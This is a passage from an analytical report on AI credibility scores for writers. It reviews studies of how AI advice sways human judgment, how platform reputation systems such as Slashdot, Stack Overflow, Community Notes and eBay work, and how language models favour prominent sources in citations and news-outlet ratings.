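In *Exploring the Use of Personalized AI for Identifying Misinformation on Social Media*, Jahanbakhsh, Katsis and colleagues (2023) had earlier found that an AI influenced people more as they used it, even when it had no information that its user lacked. Participants marked 78 tweets about Covid-19 as accurate or inaccurate, in three feeds of 26. Each person's answers on the first feed trained two identical copies of a model to predict how that person would judge other tweets. One copy made hidden predictions on the second feed, and the other showed its predictions beside the tweets on the third. Both were retrained after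 every four answers.

The 50 participants in the analysis agreed with the AI's predictions 65.6% of the time when the predictions were hidden and 74.7% of the time when they were visible, a difference of about two tweets per feed. The gap widened as the models retrained. Participants understood that the AI was guessing their opinions, and the researchers had asked them to correct it, but their judgments still moved towards its predictions.

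The visible model learned from answers it had already influenced, which created a small feedback loop. This makes the widening gap harder to interpret, because people may have relied on the AI more and more, or its predictions may have improved because people's answers had become easier to predict. Tiredness could also have played a part, since the feed with visible predictions always came last.

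The effect disappeared on tweets for which people wrote a reason for their judgment. On those, they agreed with the visible predictions about as often as with the hidden ones. But beyond the required three reasons per feed, participants chose which judgments to give reasons for, and they tended to choose tweets they felt sure about, so they may have been harder to sway on those. The idea that writing reasons makes people reconsider has some support, since the odds that someone changed an answer were almost twice as high when they gave a reason, though the whole dataset contains only 100 changes.

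### Effort and skill after the AI is gone

The experiments with faces and dots measured people's own answers while the AI was still present, but two newer experiments measured them after it was removed. In a reading-comprehension experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 85 people worked with an AI and 83 without one, and then everyone did three problems alone. Those who had worked with the AI solved 76% of these problems, compared with 89% for the other group. They also skipped more problems than the other group, which skipped about 1%.

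Someone who skips a problem may be unwilling to try rather than unable to solve it. Part of the gap may come from annoyance at losing a helpful tool halfway through a task, which would wear off. The test also came straight after the help ended, so it gives little evidence of what people could do a week later.

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) covers a longer period and a task much closer to credibility scoring. Over a month, 67 participants judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake, discussed their judgments with an AI, and then judged new items alone. They did 21% better with the AI's help, but on the items they judged alone, they did 15.3% worse in the fourth week than at the start.

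This is the most direct evidence that AI advice on news can leave people worse at judging it, but it comes from a small group. The study also compared the same people at two points in time, so boredom after a month of headlines might account for some of the decline.

These results seem to conflict with the dots experiment, where an accurate program improved people's own estimates. The difference may come from the tasks. Estimating dots takes one skill, and people who see a run of right answers learn how far off they usually are, whereas each headline depends on different facts, so learning that one story is false may not help with the next. If so, credibility scores would teach readers more about things that recur, such as a particular writer's habits, than about how to spot falsehoods in general.

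### Can people ignore a source with a bad rating?

People who judge for themselves still have to decide how much weight to give each source. An experiment with 204 participants tested this using pairs of slot machines, in which one machine paid out on 75% of plays and the other on 25%. Participants never saw the real result of a play. Instead, a computer-generated informant reported it, and a rating of one to three stars showed how reliable the informant was. Three-star informants were always right, two-star informants were right 75% of the time, and one-star informants 50%. The researchers explained the ratings in advance and quizzed participants on them. Bonuses depended on the real payouts, so there was no reward for believing a false report.

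People gave more weight to better-rated sources. Measured in log-odds, a two-star report affected their next choice about a third as much as a three-star report. A one-star report was no more informative than a coin toss, so it should have had no effect, but it had about a sixth of the effect of a three-star report. People were about five percentage points more likely to stay with a machine after a one-star source reported a win than after it reported a loss, and this made their choices worse. But in an earlier version with 104 people, a source that was right 50% of the time had no detectable effect, so people's failure to ignore such sources may be small or depend on the set-up.

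People also learned selectively from one-star and two-star sources. They learned when the report was good news, but there was no reliable sign that they learned when it was bad news. Only three-star sources could persuade them that they had chosen badly. A low credibility score might affect Pryce's readers in the same way. Those who hope electricity prices will fall may accept her forecast of a fall and remember her score only when she predicts a rise.

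Three-star reports also had more influence when they came just after a one-star report about the same pair of machines. If that carries over to news, a low score for one writer could increase the influence of a high-scoring rival whose work appears next to hers. The experiment was otherwise a best case for ratings, because the stars were accurate and everyone knew exactly what they meant, while a reader who sees a 60 beside Pryce's name has to guess what the score means.

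### Judging first and seeing the score later

Asking readers for their own opinion before showing them the score would preserve their private impressions, but it seems to help the readers themselves less. Lu and colleagues studied chains of readers and found that showing the label after a first judgment made no clear difference to final accuracy. Participants in the faces and dots experiments always answered first but still absorbed the AI's bias over time. The people who discussed headlines with an AI for a month also made their own assessments.

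People who judge first can also hold on to a wrong answer too firmly. *Beyond AI advice* tests an arrangement that avoids this, in which a person and an AI judge separately and a second person decides if they disagree. This second person often sided with the AI when it was right, whereas people who received correct AI advice that contradicted them adopted it too rarely. In a comparison based on more than 50,000 human choices, the arrangement also did better than people who saw the AI's advice with an explanation, except where people's own accuracy was no better than chance.

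The arithmetic shows why. The method amounts to a majority vote between two people and an AI. If the AI is right 80% of the time and all three make unrelated errors, the results are:

| Accuracy of each person | Accuracy of the final answer | Cases that need a second person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 65% | 50% |
| 60% | 74% | 44% |
| 70% | 83% | 38% |
| 80% | 90% | 32% |

Combining people's separate judgments with those of a good AI lowers accuracy when people know little, but improves it a lot when they know about as much as the AI. It would have lowered accuracy in Lu and colleagues' Covid-19 experiment, where readers did little better than guessing.

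The method takes more work, though. If people are 70% accurate, 1,000 claims would need about 1,380 human judgments, compared with 1,000 if each person received the AI's advice. Asking ordinary readers to judge first also takes time. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues' participants needed about an hour for 78 tweets, a few written reasons and a survey, or roughly 45 seconds per tweet. At that rate, someone who scrolls past 200 posts a day would spend two and a half hours judging them.

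No platform could ask its users to explain themselves every time. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest asking only occasionally, hoping that the chance of being asked will keep people alert the rest of the time. They left testing this to later experiments.

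## Reputation systems and the quality of discussion

Some websites have scored their users for more than twenty years. A reputation system records how others rated a user's past contributions and uses that record to decide how later ones are displayed, for example by showing it beside the user's name or moving the user's posts up the page. These systems provide the best available evidence on how a lasting score affects a person. They differ from AI credibility scores in that the ratings come from many users instead of one AI, and users reward comments for being funny or agreeable as well as for being right.

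### A head start on Slashdot

Slashdot, a technology news site, had one of the first large reputation systems. In 2003 each comment had a score from −1 to +5. A registered user's comment normally started at +1 and an anonymous one at 0. Slashdot also kept a tally for each user, called karma, which rose when others rated the user's comments well and when the user helped with moderation. Comments by users with very high karma started at +2, and those by users with very low karma started at 0 or −1.

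Slashdot also used karma to determine who could rate comments. It gave high-karma users five points at a time, each of which could raise or lower one comment's score by one. Other users, called meta-moderators, checked samples of these decisions and marked them fair or unfair. By default, readers saw replies only if they scored at least 4 and thread-opening comments only if they scored at least 1.

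Lampe and Resnick (2004), in *Slash(dot) and Burn*, analysed two months of logs covering 489,948 comments, 293,608 moderations and almost 1.6 million checks by meta-moderators. They used those checks as their main measure of quality. Meta-moderators agreed with 92% of the decisions they saw, but with only 77% of the negative ones.

| Starting score | Received any moderation | Finished higher than it started | Finished at 4 or 5 |
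| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 9% | 7% | 0.6% |
| 0 | 25% | 11% | 1.9% |
| +1 | 29% | 22% | 7.3% |
| +2 | 30% | 27% | 15.7% |

A comment with the karma bonus was about twice as likely to reach 4 or 5 as one that started at +1. Much of that gap exists because it needed only two more points to reach 4, instead of three. After Lampe and Resnick adjusted for karma, length and timing, an extra starting point raised the predicted final score by 1.08 points. If moderators had ignored the starting score, the figure would have been 1.00, so the head start lasted but hardly grew. One reason is that 72% of comments received no moderation. The advantage could still grow from one comment to the next, since a high final score added to the karma that earned the bonus.

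Mistakes often went uncorrected. When at least two-thirds of meta-moderators thought a down-vote was unfair, another moderator reversed it only 40% of the time. Corrections were also less likely for lower-scoring comments, falling from 57% for comments at 4 to 25% for comments at −1. Moderators, like other readers, could filter out low-scoring comments, so fewer of them would have seen the mistake. An unlucky low score for Joan Pryce, the invented energy writer, could last for the same reason.

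Lampe and Resnick also write that comments with higher starting scores received their first moderation sooner. The medians they report show the opposite, rising from 37 minutes for a starting score of −1 to 108 minutes for +2, so this claim is best left aside. Timing clearly mattered, since moderators rated 59% of the earliest fifth of comments in a discussion and 7% of the last fifth.

### Points, badges and privileges on Stack Overflow

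On Stack Overflow, the programmers' help site, an up-vote on an answer earns its author 10 points. Points unlock privileges, such as commenting on other people's posts at 50 and voting to close questions at 3,000. The author's total appears beside every post, along with bronze, silver and gold badges for particular achievements.

Smirnova, Reitzig and Sorenson (2022), in *Building Status in an Online Community*, studied how users gain status, using nine years of posts by 30,418 people and two online experiments. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Gaining Status in an Online Community*, newcomers gained status mainly by asking questions, and their answers and comments added little. Users in the middle had to write answers that others appreciated. Near the top, users also gained status from comments, which are hard to evaluate without reading the whole discussion, and their existing status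 became a main reason they gained more.

If credibility scores work similarly, Pryce's early score would depend on claims that people can check, such as last month's electricity prices. A famous rival could gain more from broad opinions about energy policy, because readers would judge those opinions by the rival's reputation. Cumulative advantage would then be strongest for the claims that are hardest to verify.

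Points can also be a poor guide to skill. One Stack Overflow user with 1,926 points had earned 92% of them from a single question.

In *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms*, Dev, Karahalios and Sundaram (2019) tried to measure how much a writer's displayed record affects later votes. They used about 1.9 million answers from three related sites, covering English usage, mathematics and general computing. Good writers tend to have better records and also write better answers, so simply comparing votes can't separate the effect of the record from that of the answer. Dev and colleagues therefore looked for a part of the record that depends on luck. Someone who answers a question that 50,000 people read will get more votes than someone who gives an equally good answer to a question that 500 people read. If writers who were lucky in this way also get more votes on their next answers, the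 displayed record is probably the reason. Economists call such a source of luck an instrumental variable.

In the estimates for the English site, doubling a user's points would raise an answer that would otherwise get four votes to only about 4.3 votes. Gold badges mattered much more. By one of the lower estimates, a first gold badge would raise the same answer to about 5.5 votes. Ordinary regression understated the effect of gold badges by a factor of 1.6 to 2.2. The badges mattered about twice as much on the English site as on the mathematics site, perhaps because voters can check a proof more easily than a judgment about style.

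Part of the badge effect that Dev and colleagues found could come from skill. They rejected the number of answers a user had written as an instrument, because practice might make people better at answering. But the instruments they kept, such as the combined views of all the questions a user had answered, are totals that also grow with every answer.

### Karma on Reddit and LessWrong

Reddit combines the votes on a user's posts and comments into a public karma total, and many of its communities turn away newcomers whose total is too low. Dev and colleagues cite a study by Yuyang Liang, which found that users with higher comment karma tended to get higher ratings on their questions and comments. This is only a correlation, and the ratings themselves may be a weak measure of quality. In a game called GuessTheKarma, people chose between images in 400 pairs without seeing the votes, and Reddit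 scores predicted their choices poorly. Eric Gilbert found that Reddit users had overlooked 52% of the most popular links the first time someone submitted them.

On LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI, votes from users with more karma count for more. This might improve rankings if those users judge better, but it could also favour the views that were popular when the site was young. Two veterans whose votes are worth six points each can outvote ten newcomers whose votes are worth one, and newcomers who agree with the veterans will earn karma faster. LessWrong tries to reduce this problem by letting users vote separately on whether a comment is good and whether they agree with it. There appears to be no comparable measurement of how well this works.

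### Agreement across viewpoints in Community Notes

Community Notes, the system on X that lets users add context to misleading posts, doesn't rely on a simple vote count. New contributors can write notes only after enough of their ratings of other people's notes have matched the eventual outcome. Writers whose notes repeatedly fail can lose the right to write more. Contributors appear under aliases, so fame elsewhere shouldn't help them.

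A note becomes public only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. X's software estimates this from past ratings. In the basic model, the predicted rating that user u gives note n, where 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful, is:

predicted rating = μ + i(u) + i(n) + f(u) × f(n)

Here μ is the average rating, i(u) is how generous the rater is, and i(n) is how helpful the note seems to people of all views. The two f values place the rater and the note on a scale of opinion, which the software infers from who tends to agree with whom. The standard rule has been that i(n) must reach about 0.40.

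Suppose μ is 0.2, all raters are equally generous (i(u) = 0), and their f values are +0.8 on one side and −0.8 on the other. Note A has an i(n) of 0.2 and an f(n) of 0.4, so one side rates it 0.72 and the other 0.08. Note B has an i(n) of 0.4 and an f(n) of 0, so both sides rate it 0.6. If 90% of the raters come from the side that likes A, A has the higher average (0.66 against 0.60), but only B appears.

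This rule makes it harder for one group to dominate, but a true note that one side dislikes may never appear. It can also reward conformity, because raters who want a good record should rate notes by whether they will succeed, which can differ from whether they are accurate.

The clearest evidence on Community Notes is about how far posts spread. Isaac Slaughter and three co-authors (2025) followed about 40,000 posts for which someone had proposed a note, and compared those that received a public note with weighted combinations of similar posts that didn't. Reposts fell by a little under half after a note appeared, but by only about a ninth over a post's whole life, because much of the sharing had happened before then. The study didn't test whether contributors' records made the notes better.

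In July 2025 X began a pilot that lets developers connect AI systems that write Community Notes. Under X's announced rules, the AI systems can't rate notes, so human raters still decide which ones appear. The systems must earn the right to publish by writing notes that people find helpful, and their notes are labeled as AI-written. There is much less evidence on AI-written notes than on human ones. One risk is that AI systems can write far more notes than volunteers have time to rate. Another is that developers who tune them for good ratings might produce persuasive notes instead of accurate ones.

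These notes could also affect credibility scores, because the re-ranking proposal for X described earlier would use context notes as evidence about each post. If AI systems wrote most of the notes, an AI scorer that used them would be relying partly on the output of similar systems, and the human raters would be the main independent check.

### What a good record is worth

The case for reputation systems is strongest in markets where buyers can't inspect goods or meet sellers. On eBay, buyers normally pay before the seller ships anything. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, ran the first controlled field experiment on such a system. John Swanson, an experienced postcard dealer and one of the researchers, prepared matched pairs of vintage postcard lots. A random device determined which lot in each pair he sold under his established identity and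 which he sold under a new one with no record. Shipping, billing and payment were the same for both.

Buyers were willing to pay the established identity more, by 8.1% of the selling price, or about $1.20 on a $15 lot. Swanson sold similar goods equally honestly under all his names, so the difference came from that identity's record, not from better service.

A premium like this helps keep sellers honest, because cheating puts future earnings at risk. It also costs honest newcomers money, partly because any seller could escape a bad record by registering under a new name, which gave buyers a reason to distrust every new name. There is less reason for such distrust when credibility scores are attached to real people. Pryce can't easily become someone else, so a scorer could treat a missing record as neutral without giving unreliable writers an easy way to escape their records.

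Negative ratings had less effect than theory predicts. In a second experiment, one or two negative ratings didn't change what buyers would pay Swanson's new identities. Resnick and colleagues also reviewed 15 earlier studies, whose results conflicted. In a study of collectible coins, a third negative rating cut the price by 11%. A study of golf clubs found that negative ratings had no significant effect and that each additional positive rating was worth much less than the one before.

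Ratings also seem to filter out some poor contributions. About a quarter of Slashdot comments finished at −1 or 0, which put them outside the default view, and most meta-moderators thought the moderation decisions were fair. Work cited by Dev and colleagues found that misplaced product reviews on Amazon attracted more votes, and that the votes were more positive or negative the further out of place the review was. These votes should help move reviews to a better position. But agreement among raters doesn't prove that readers end up better informed, and Lampe and Resnick left the effect on readers to later research.

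### What happens to people with bad ratings

*How Community Feedback Shapes User Behavior* (Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec, 2014) found that ratings made users' writing worse, although a reputation system should improve it if people learn from their ratings. The study covered 42 million comments and about 140 million votes on CNN, Breitbart, the gaming site IGN and the Korean entertainment site Allkpop, from March 2012 to August 2013.

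They needed a measure of quality that didn't depend on a user's reputation, so they trained a model to predict a comment's share of up-votes from its words alone. Its predictions correlated only weakly with the actual shares (0.22). To check the model, they had outside readers judge 171 comments without knowing who wrote them. The model's predictions explained 25% of the variation in those judgments, compared with 12% for the actual votes.

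The researchers then paired users whose comments had almost identical predicted quality but very different votes. One comment in each pair was in the top quarter of its site by share of up-votes, and the other was in the bottom quarter. The two users also had similar records and wrote comments of similar length. CNN alone provided 35,640 pairs.

Over their next three comments, users who got a bad rating wrote worse, as measured by the model, while those who got a good rating didn't reliably improve. Users wrote about 30% more often after a bad rating and 20% more often after a good one, while those who got no feedback wrote about 15% less often. In the week after a bad rating, users also gave other people more down-votes.

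Other users' perceptions changed too. After a user's comment on CNN was rated badly, the share of up-votes on their later comments in the same discussion was 48 percentage points lower than a model predicted from the text. The gap was much smaller for their comments in other discussions. Errors in the model may explain some of the gap, but it is consistent with a loop in which a bad rating leads a user to write worse comments, and more of them, and leads others to vote more harshly on each.

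This evidence has limits that matter for credibility scores. The paired CNN users had averaged about 67% up-votes on their earlier comments, compared with 82% of all votes on the site, so the results mostly describe people who already had poor records. A model that looks only at words and pairs of words also misses a lot, including insults written in ordinary words. Someone who was becoming angrier might write such an insult, get down-voted for it, and go on getting angrier whatever the votes had been. A down-vote also comes without a reason, whereas a score of 60 with a list of the claims that failed would let Pryce know what to correct. Cheng and colleagues also suggest that people might respond differently to feedback from an authority they trust.

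Because ignored users wrote less, Cheng and colleagues suggest that giving no feedback may discourage bad behaviour better than punishing it. But silence may discourage good writers too. If a scorer never checks newcomers, some of the good ones may conclude that nobody is paying attention and stop writing.

### Inflated and manufactured reputations

Reputation scores lose information when almost everyone scores well. Sellers on eBay got negative feedback only 1% of the time. On Breitbart, three-quarters of the comments with at least ten votes had 96% or more up-votes, so a comment with 95% was in the lowest-rated quarter, though a reader who didn't know how people usually voted there would think it had done very well.

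On eBay, buyers and sellers rated each other, so a buyer who complained risked a complaint in return. An AI scorer doesn't face that risk, so its scores may be less inflated than human ratings. But a scorer trained on human ratings could still learn to inflate its scores.

People can also gain reputation by cheating. *Reputation Gaming in Stack Overflow* (2021) examines abuses on the site, including rings of users who vote for one another. The more attention a score brings, the more such a ring can gain. The damage can last, because members keep using the privileges they gained until someone notices.

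### Better, better known, or both

Most of this evidence doesn't establish why users with high reputations get more votes. They may write better, people may recognise them, or both. They may also have learned to write what the community likes, which isn't the same as writing well.

Researchers can separate these explanations by changing the record while keeping the person the same, as Resnick and colleagues did by giving one dealer two identities. Randomly giving awards to some of many equally productive people, as was done on Wikipedia, works similarly. When an experiment isn't possible, researchers can compare similarly worded comments or use differences in reputation that came from luck on past questions, but both methods depend on assumptions that the data can't confirm.

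Hiding the author's name is a more direct test. Taylor, Muchnik and colleagues (2023), in *Identity effects in social media*, did this for 89 weeks on a news site similar to Reddit, with nearly 350,000 comments by 3,725 people. According to an early abstract of the experiment (Taylor, 2014, *New Working Paper*), a random 5% of viewers couldn't see who had written a given comment. If these viewers rate a well-known commenter as highly as other viewers do, the name isn't affecting the votes.

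In *A Comment on Identity Effects in Social Media, Taylor et al. (2023)*, Chand, Weiß and Gutzeit (2024) summarise Taylor et al. as finding that seeing commenters' names accounted for 28% to 61% of the variation in votes associated with their output, reputation and habit of returning votes. Suppose a veteran's comments get 20 more up-votes per 1,000 views than another commenter's when both names are visible, and 12 more when the names are hidden. Seeing the names then accounts for 8 of the 20 extra votes, or 40% of the veteran's lead.

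The other 60% isn't necessarily quality, because some viewers may recognise a regular's style, and any running score beside a comment would include votes from people who had seen the name. The experiment also measured approval, not accuracy.

Platforms have hidden scores as well as names, but they have published much less about the results. Reddit lets moderators hide a new comment's score for up to a day so that early votes don't influence later ones. YouTube removed public dislike counts in 2021, after a test in which it said fewer people used dislikes to attack videos. The company behind the commenting software that Cheng and colleagues studied later hid down-votes too. None of these changes came with a public measurement of whether better contributions rose.

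Dev and colleagues suggest showing votes and badges only after a person has voted, and delaying voting for a fixed time based on how long past questions took to get answers. They didn't test either idea, and warn that voters might rely on other cues, such as an author's fame outside the site. Showing answers in random order would remove the advantage of a high position, but most contributions are dull, so readers would see many dull answers.

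A compromise is to hide names from only some viewers and use their votes to help rank posts for everyone. A small share of viewers is enough, so most readers could still see who is speaking. Taylor and colleagues simulated this approach, and MIT Sloan reports that it improved the quality of what users saw. That result comes from a simulation, though, and on a real site people might reveal who they are, for example by signing their comments.

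## Whether AI scorers favour those who are already prominent

A platform can hide a commenter's name from its users, but it is harder to hide a famous writer from an AI scorer, because the model may have been trained on thousands of pages about the writer. If this raises the writer's score, it creates a feedback loop. The high score brings readers, some of them write about or link to the writer, and those mentions raise the next score.

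Even a small weight on prominence can widen the gap between the scores of equally accurate writers. Suppose a scorer's rating is 80% accuracy and 20% prominence, both on a scale from 0 to 100. Joan Pryce, the invented energy writer, and a rival both get 80% of their claims right, but the rival's prominence is 50 and hers is 10. The rival scores 74 and Pryce scores 66. If the higher score attracts enough readers to raise the rival's prominence to 90, the scores become 82 and 66. The gap doubles from 8 points to 16, although neither writer's accuracy has changed.

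Even if an operator leaves prominence out of the scoring formula, the model might still favour it because of its training. Researchers have looked for this bias in the references that models choose and in the ratings they give news outlets.

### The papers that models cite

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) checked the references that ten models produced and kept the ones that existed. The median reference had between 359 and 1,132 citations, depending on the model, while the typical paper in the four fields studied had 50 to 100. This comparison exaggerates the bias, because human authors also favour well-cited papers. The two models with the lowest medians also invented the most references. Part of the preference for famous work may therefore be a side effect of avoiding made-up references, since famous papers are the ones a model can cite correctly.

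*Citing Less Critically* (2026) makes a fairer comparison between the references that six models chose and those that human authors chose for the same type of citation. The models' choices were 1.3 to 4.5 times as highly cited. For the DeepSeek, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.0 models, the ratio was above 3.5.

The literature review in *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) describes experiments by Algaba and colleagues in which models strongly favoured highly cited papers and prestigious journals. But the models showed weaker biases by gender, ethnicity and country than real citations do.

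These audits can't show whether models favour papers because they are famous or because they are good. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* comes closer, because its researchers removed the visible signs of fame. They collected 120 real papers on knowledge distillation (training a small AI model to imitate a larger one), each with between 50 and 500 citations. They kept the titles and abstracts but replaced the authors' names with invented ones, reassigned the years at random, and hid the journals and citation counts.

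Eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each wrote 120 short reviews and position pieces. For each one, the model saw 30 papers drawn at random and could cite at most ten. Without that limit, the models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 and showed no clear preference.

If the models had picked at random, the 12 most-cited papers would have received 15.6% of the citations. They received between 23.3% and 30.2%, depending on the model. Each model also left between 2 and 20 papers uncited, although each paper appeared about 30 times and random picking would almost never leave even one uncited.

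The models largely agreed on which papers to favour. After correction for noise, the correlation between two models' preferences averaged 0.71, ranging from 0.77 to 0.83 for models from the same company and from 0.63 to 0.70 for models from different companies. Combining models therefore helped little more than choosing the best one. The best mixture of the eleven had 55% of the average model's excess concentration, compared with 60% for the best single model.

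Eight human experts chose from 53 of the same lists under the same limit, and their choices were about as spread out as random ones. The 12 papers they cited most got 18.9% of their citations, against 18.7% expected by chance, while the models' top 12 got 24.5% to 31.9% on those lists. One expert completed 41 of the 53 lists, so the human sample is limited. Still, the researchers calculate that any preference the experts shared was at most 7.5% as strong as the average model's.

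The models preferred papers about core methods to papers about applications. GPT-5 mini's preferences hardly changed when other models reworded every title and abstract, and they followed the text when the researchers moved the titles and abstracts to different records. Displayed reputation therefore can't explain the concentration, though reputation the models had already absorbed might. The models may have learned from past citations what a much-cited paper is usually about, or they may apply a common standard for what makes a paper worth citing. The researchers leave this open. If models have absorbed such a pattern for writers too, Pryce would score higher by covering the subjects that prominent energy writers cover, even if the scorer never saw her name.

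### What happened with repeated use

The researchers also ran eight of the models for 12 rounds, adding each round's 120 AI-written papers to the pool. By the last round, only one paper in 12 was real. The models cited a real paper 63% of the times it appeared, up from 33% at the start, but the real papers' share of all citations fell to 15.6%.

The models' underlying preference for real papers didn't seem to grow stronger. Real papers were cited more often per appearance partly because each list contained fewer of them, so they had fewer strong rivals. The researchers tested this by comparing lists within the same round, which by chance contained different numbers of real papers. In all eight models, a real paper was less likely to be cited when it faced more real rivals, though the effect was negligible in the models with little preference for real papers.

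The simulation shows what happens when fixed preferences are applied to a growing pool of papers. A citation never made a paper more likely to appear in later lists, so the simulation did not include the kind of feedback loop that would affect Pryce.

### Ratings of news outlets

Rating news outlets is closer to rating people, because the model scores a source instead of choosing a reference. In *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, a study they later expanded to nine models, Yang and Menczer (2023) gave each model the web addresses of 7,523 news sites. The model rated each site's credibility from 0 to 1, or answered −1 if it didn't know the site.

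On the 3,077 sites that all nine models rated, their ratings had an average correlation of 0.79 with one another but only 0.50 with human experts' ratings. The models probably learned from much of the same text, so a second model's agreement is weak evidence that the first was right.

A site's popularity mainly affected whether it got a rating at all. All the models rated fewer of the little-known sites, and larger models declined more often than smaller ones from the same company. The ratings that little-known sites did get were not clearly less accurate. This is mildly good news for Pryce, who would be more likely to get no score than an unfairly low one.

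Models also mixed up obscure sites. Five of the nine mistook the American Lyme Disease Foundation's website for that of the Animal Legal Defense Fund, which has a similar web address. The equivalent error for people would be scoring Pryce on the record of someone else with her name.

Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, gave six models the homepage text of 2,286 English-language news sites and compared the models' ratings with NewsGuard's. The models correctly classified 85% to 97% of the sites NewsGuard rated unreliable, but GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick also classified about a third of the reliable sites as unreliable.

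Models wrongly marked down reliable right-leaning outlets more often than centrist or left-leaning ones. Loru and colleagues suspect that extremist language and misinformation often appear together in training text, so models mistake ordinary conservative journalism for the extremist kind. Yang and Menczer found a similar bias in seven of their nine models. When they told the models to answer as a political independent, the bias was no longer detectable in five of the nine.

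Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt (2026), in *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, offer a different explanation, that a model could appear to lean left because it agrees with experts. They compared three models' ratings of 47 American and German outlets with expert ratings and opinion surveys. For the American outlets, the models' credibility ratings correlated weakly with Democrats' trust (0.36 to 0.44) and not positively with Republicans'. The experts' ratings were also much closer to Democrats' views. Agreement with experts can't be the whole explanation, because the other two audits measured the tilt relative to expert ratings.

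Wenzel Neves and colleagues also found much higher agreement with experts, between 0.80 and 0.93. But one of the models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS, named the organisations behind the comparison ratings in 1.8% of its explanations, so it may partly have been repeating ratings from its training data. The outlets were also prominent enough for pollsters to ask the public about them. A model that has memorised expert ratings could do very well on such outlets but have no rating to recall for Pryce's newsletter.

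### Judging by name and by wording

Loru and colleagues tested how much a site's content mattered by giving models only its web address. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and misses and equals 1 for perfect results. Without the homepage, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash fell from 0.86 to 0.78 and GPT-4o mini from 0.79 to 0.77, so most of their accuracy didn't depend on seeing the site.

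Giving the models web tools didn't ensure that they investigated the outlets. In *Decoding AI Judgment* (2025), an earlier version of the study, two models rated 71 outlets. They could open pages and search the web, and were instructed not to use what they already knew, but they searched the web for only 20% to 23% of the outlets. Gemini looked at specific articles for 21% and GPT-4o mini for 33%. These are old models and a small sample, and current systems may search far more.

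The models' explanations suggest that wording mattered too. When asked which words on a homepage had decided their verdict, models often listed "trump", "biden" and "deep state" for unreliable sites, but reporters who debunk conspiracy theories also use those words. However, GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick treated "local news" as a sign of reliability, which would help some small outlets.

*The illusion of judgement in Large Language Models*, from Sapienza University of Rome, reports that the models relied on signals associated with reputation or ideology, while people who followed the same procedure relied on rhetoric, style and emotion. The people's judgements are therefore not an ideal standard either.

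In the most controlled test of reputation, *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) gave AI models that can read images screenshots of the same six neutral articles under the names of eight newspapers and broadcasters. They asked whether each outlet was a credible, trustworthy news source. The odds that a small Qwen model would answer "yes" were about 560 to 1 in favour for *The New York Times* and about 100 to 1 against for the *National Enquirer*.

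The question was about the source, so it was reasonable for the model to consider the outlet's name. It also ranked the eight outlets in nearly the same order as professional raters did, although it rated the *Daily Mail* too highly. More worryingly, the model still judged articles credible despite signs of poor sourcing when they carried a prestigious name, and the name affected its answer about 1.8 times as much as the quality of the sourcing did.

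Across seven models, larger ones tended to react more strongly to the outlet's name, and their rankings were closer to the experts'. An author's name didn't override the content in the same way. That is encouraging for Pryce, but the name of an author as famous as a major newspaper might still have an effect.

### How frequency could become preference

Han, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *LLM Biases*, give a mathematical reason to expect models to favour what they have seen often. They study recommendation software that uses the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A transformer predicts the next item from a history of earlier ones, and a step called attention determines how much each earlier item counts. (This has nothing to do with human attention.) For two items A and B, the total weights compare as follows:

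weight of A / weight of B = (n(A) / n(B)) × e^(s(A) − s(B))

Here n is how often an item appears in the history, and s is a relevance score that the model learns. If A appears twice as often as B and their scores are equal, A gets twice the weight. But training raises an item's score when that item is the right prediction, which happens more often for frequent items. If A's score ends up 0.7 higher than B's, the last factor is about twice as large for A, so A gets about four times B's weight.

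The effect could then reinforce itself. If users follow the recommendations and the operator retrains the software on their choices, Han and colleagues expect recommendations to narrow over time, and less popular items can be the first to disappear.

The proof covers one simplified attention unit, while a real model has many, as well as other components that could strengthen or weaken the effect. It also assumes that all items start with equal scores and that the early advantage of frequent items lasts through the rest of training. Han and colleagues cite earlier research for the second assumption but say that a general proof is difficult. The clearest version of the result also requires the two items to fit the situation about equally well, so a rare item that fits much better could still score higher.

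Extending the theory from recommendations to credibility is a bigger leap, because attention in a transformer measures influence, not approval. If thousands of articles call a politician a liar, the politician's name could strongly influence a model's answer and still lead to a low score. The theory makes it plausible that a model will be strongly affected by what it has often read about someone, but whether that helps or hurts the person depends on what people wrote.

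### How checking could help obscure people

Suppose a scorer starts with an estimate that a famous writer is right 85% of the time and an unknown one 60% of the time, and gives that estimate as much weight as 20 checked claims. It then checks ten claims by each writer, and both get eight right. The famous writer scores 83 and the unknown one 67. If it checks 400 claims by each and both get 80% right, their scores are 80 and 79. A scorer's bias towards famous people therefore matters most when it has checked few claims, and it may check obscure people's claims least.

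A scorer that relied on primary records could ignore reputation almost entirely. If Pryce writes that a power station ran at 62% of capacity last year, a scorer can check the figure against the regulator's data without considering her reputation. Objection's rules, which ranked documents highest, would have favoured an unknown writer who works from public records over a well-known one who relies on anonymous sources. Such a scorer could even lift obscure people above famous ones by rewarding accuracy that readers and editors had overlooked.

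There is some evidence that better information reduces favouritism. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) tested 12 AI agents that search on a user's behalf, for example for a hotel or a product. When the better item came from a source the agent disliked, the agent chose a worse item from a favoured source about two-thirds of the time, even though it met one fewer of the user's requirements. With the sources reversed, the agent almost never chose the worse item. Giving the agents information that was missing from the listings reduced their preference for favoured sources, as did a prompt that countered their preconceptions about sources.

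Prompts may not be enough to correct models' preferences for particular sources. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) found that simple prompts often failed to override these preferences, which sometimes outweighed the content completely.

The same preferences could affect the checking. If Pryce takes the correct figure from an obscure regulator's website and a famous newspaper prints a wrong one, a scorer that favours famous sources may mark her claim false. Checking helps her only if the scorer consults the original record, or can at least identify which source is closer to it.

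### Scoring with names hidden

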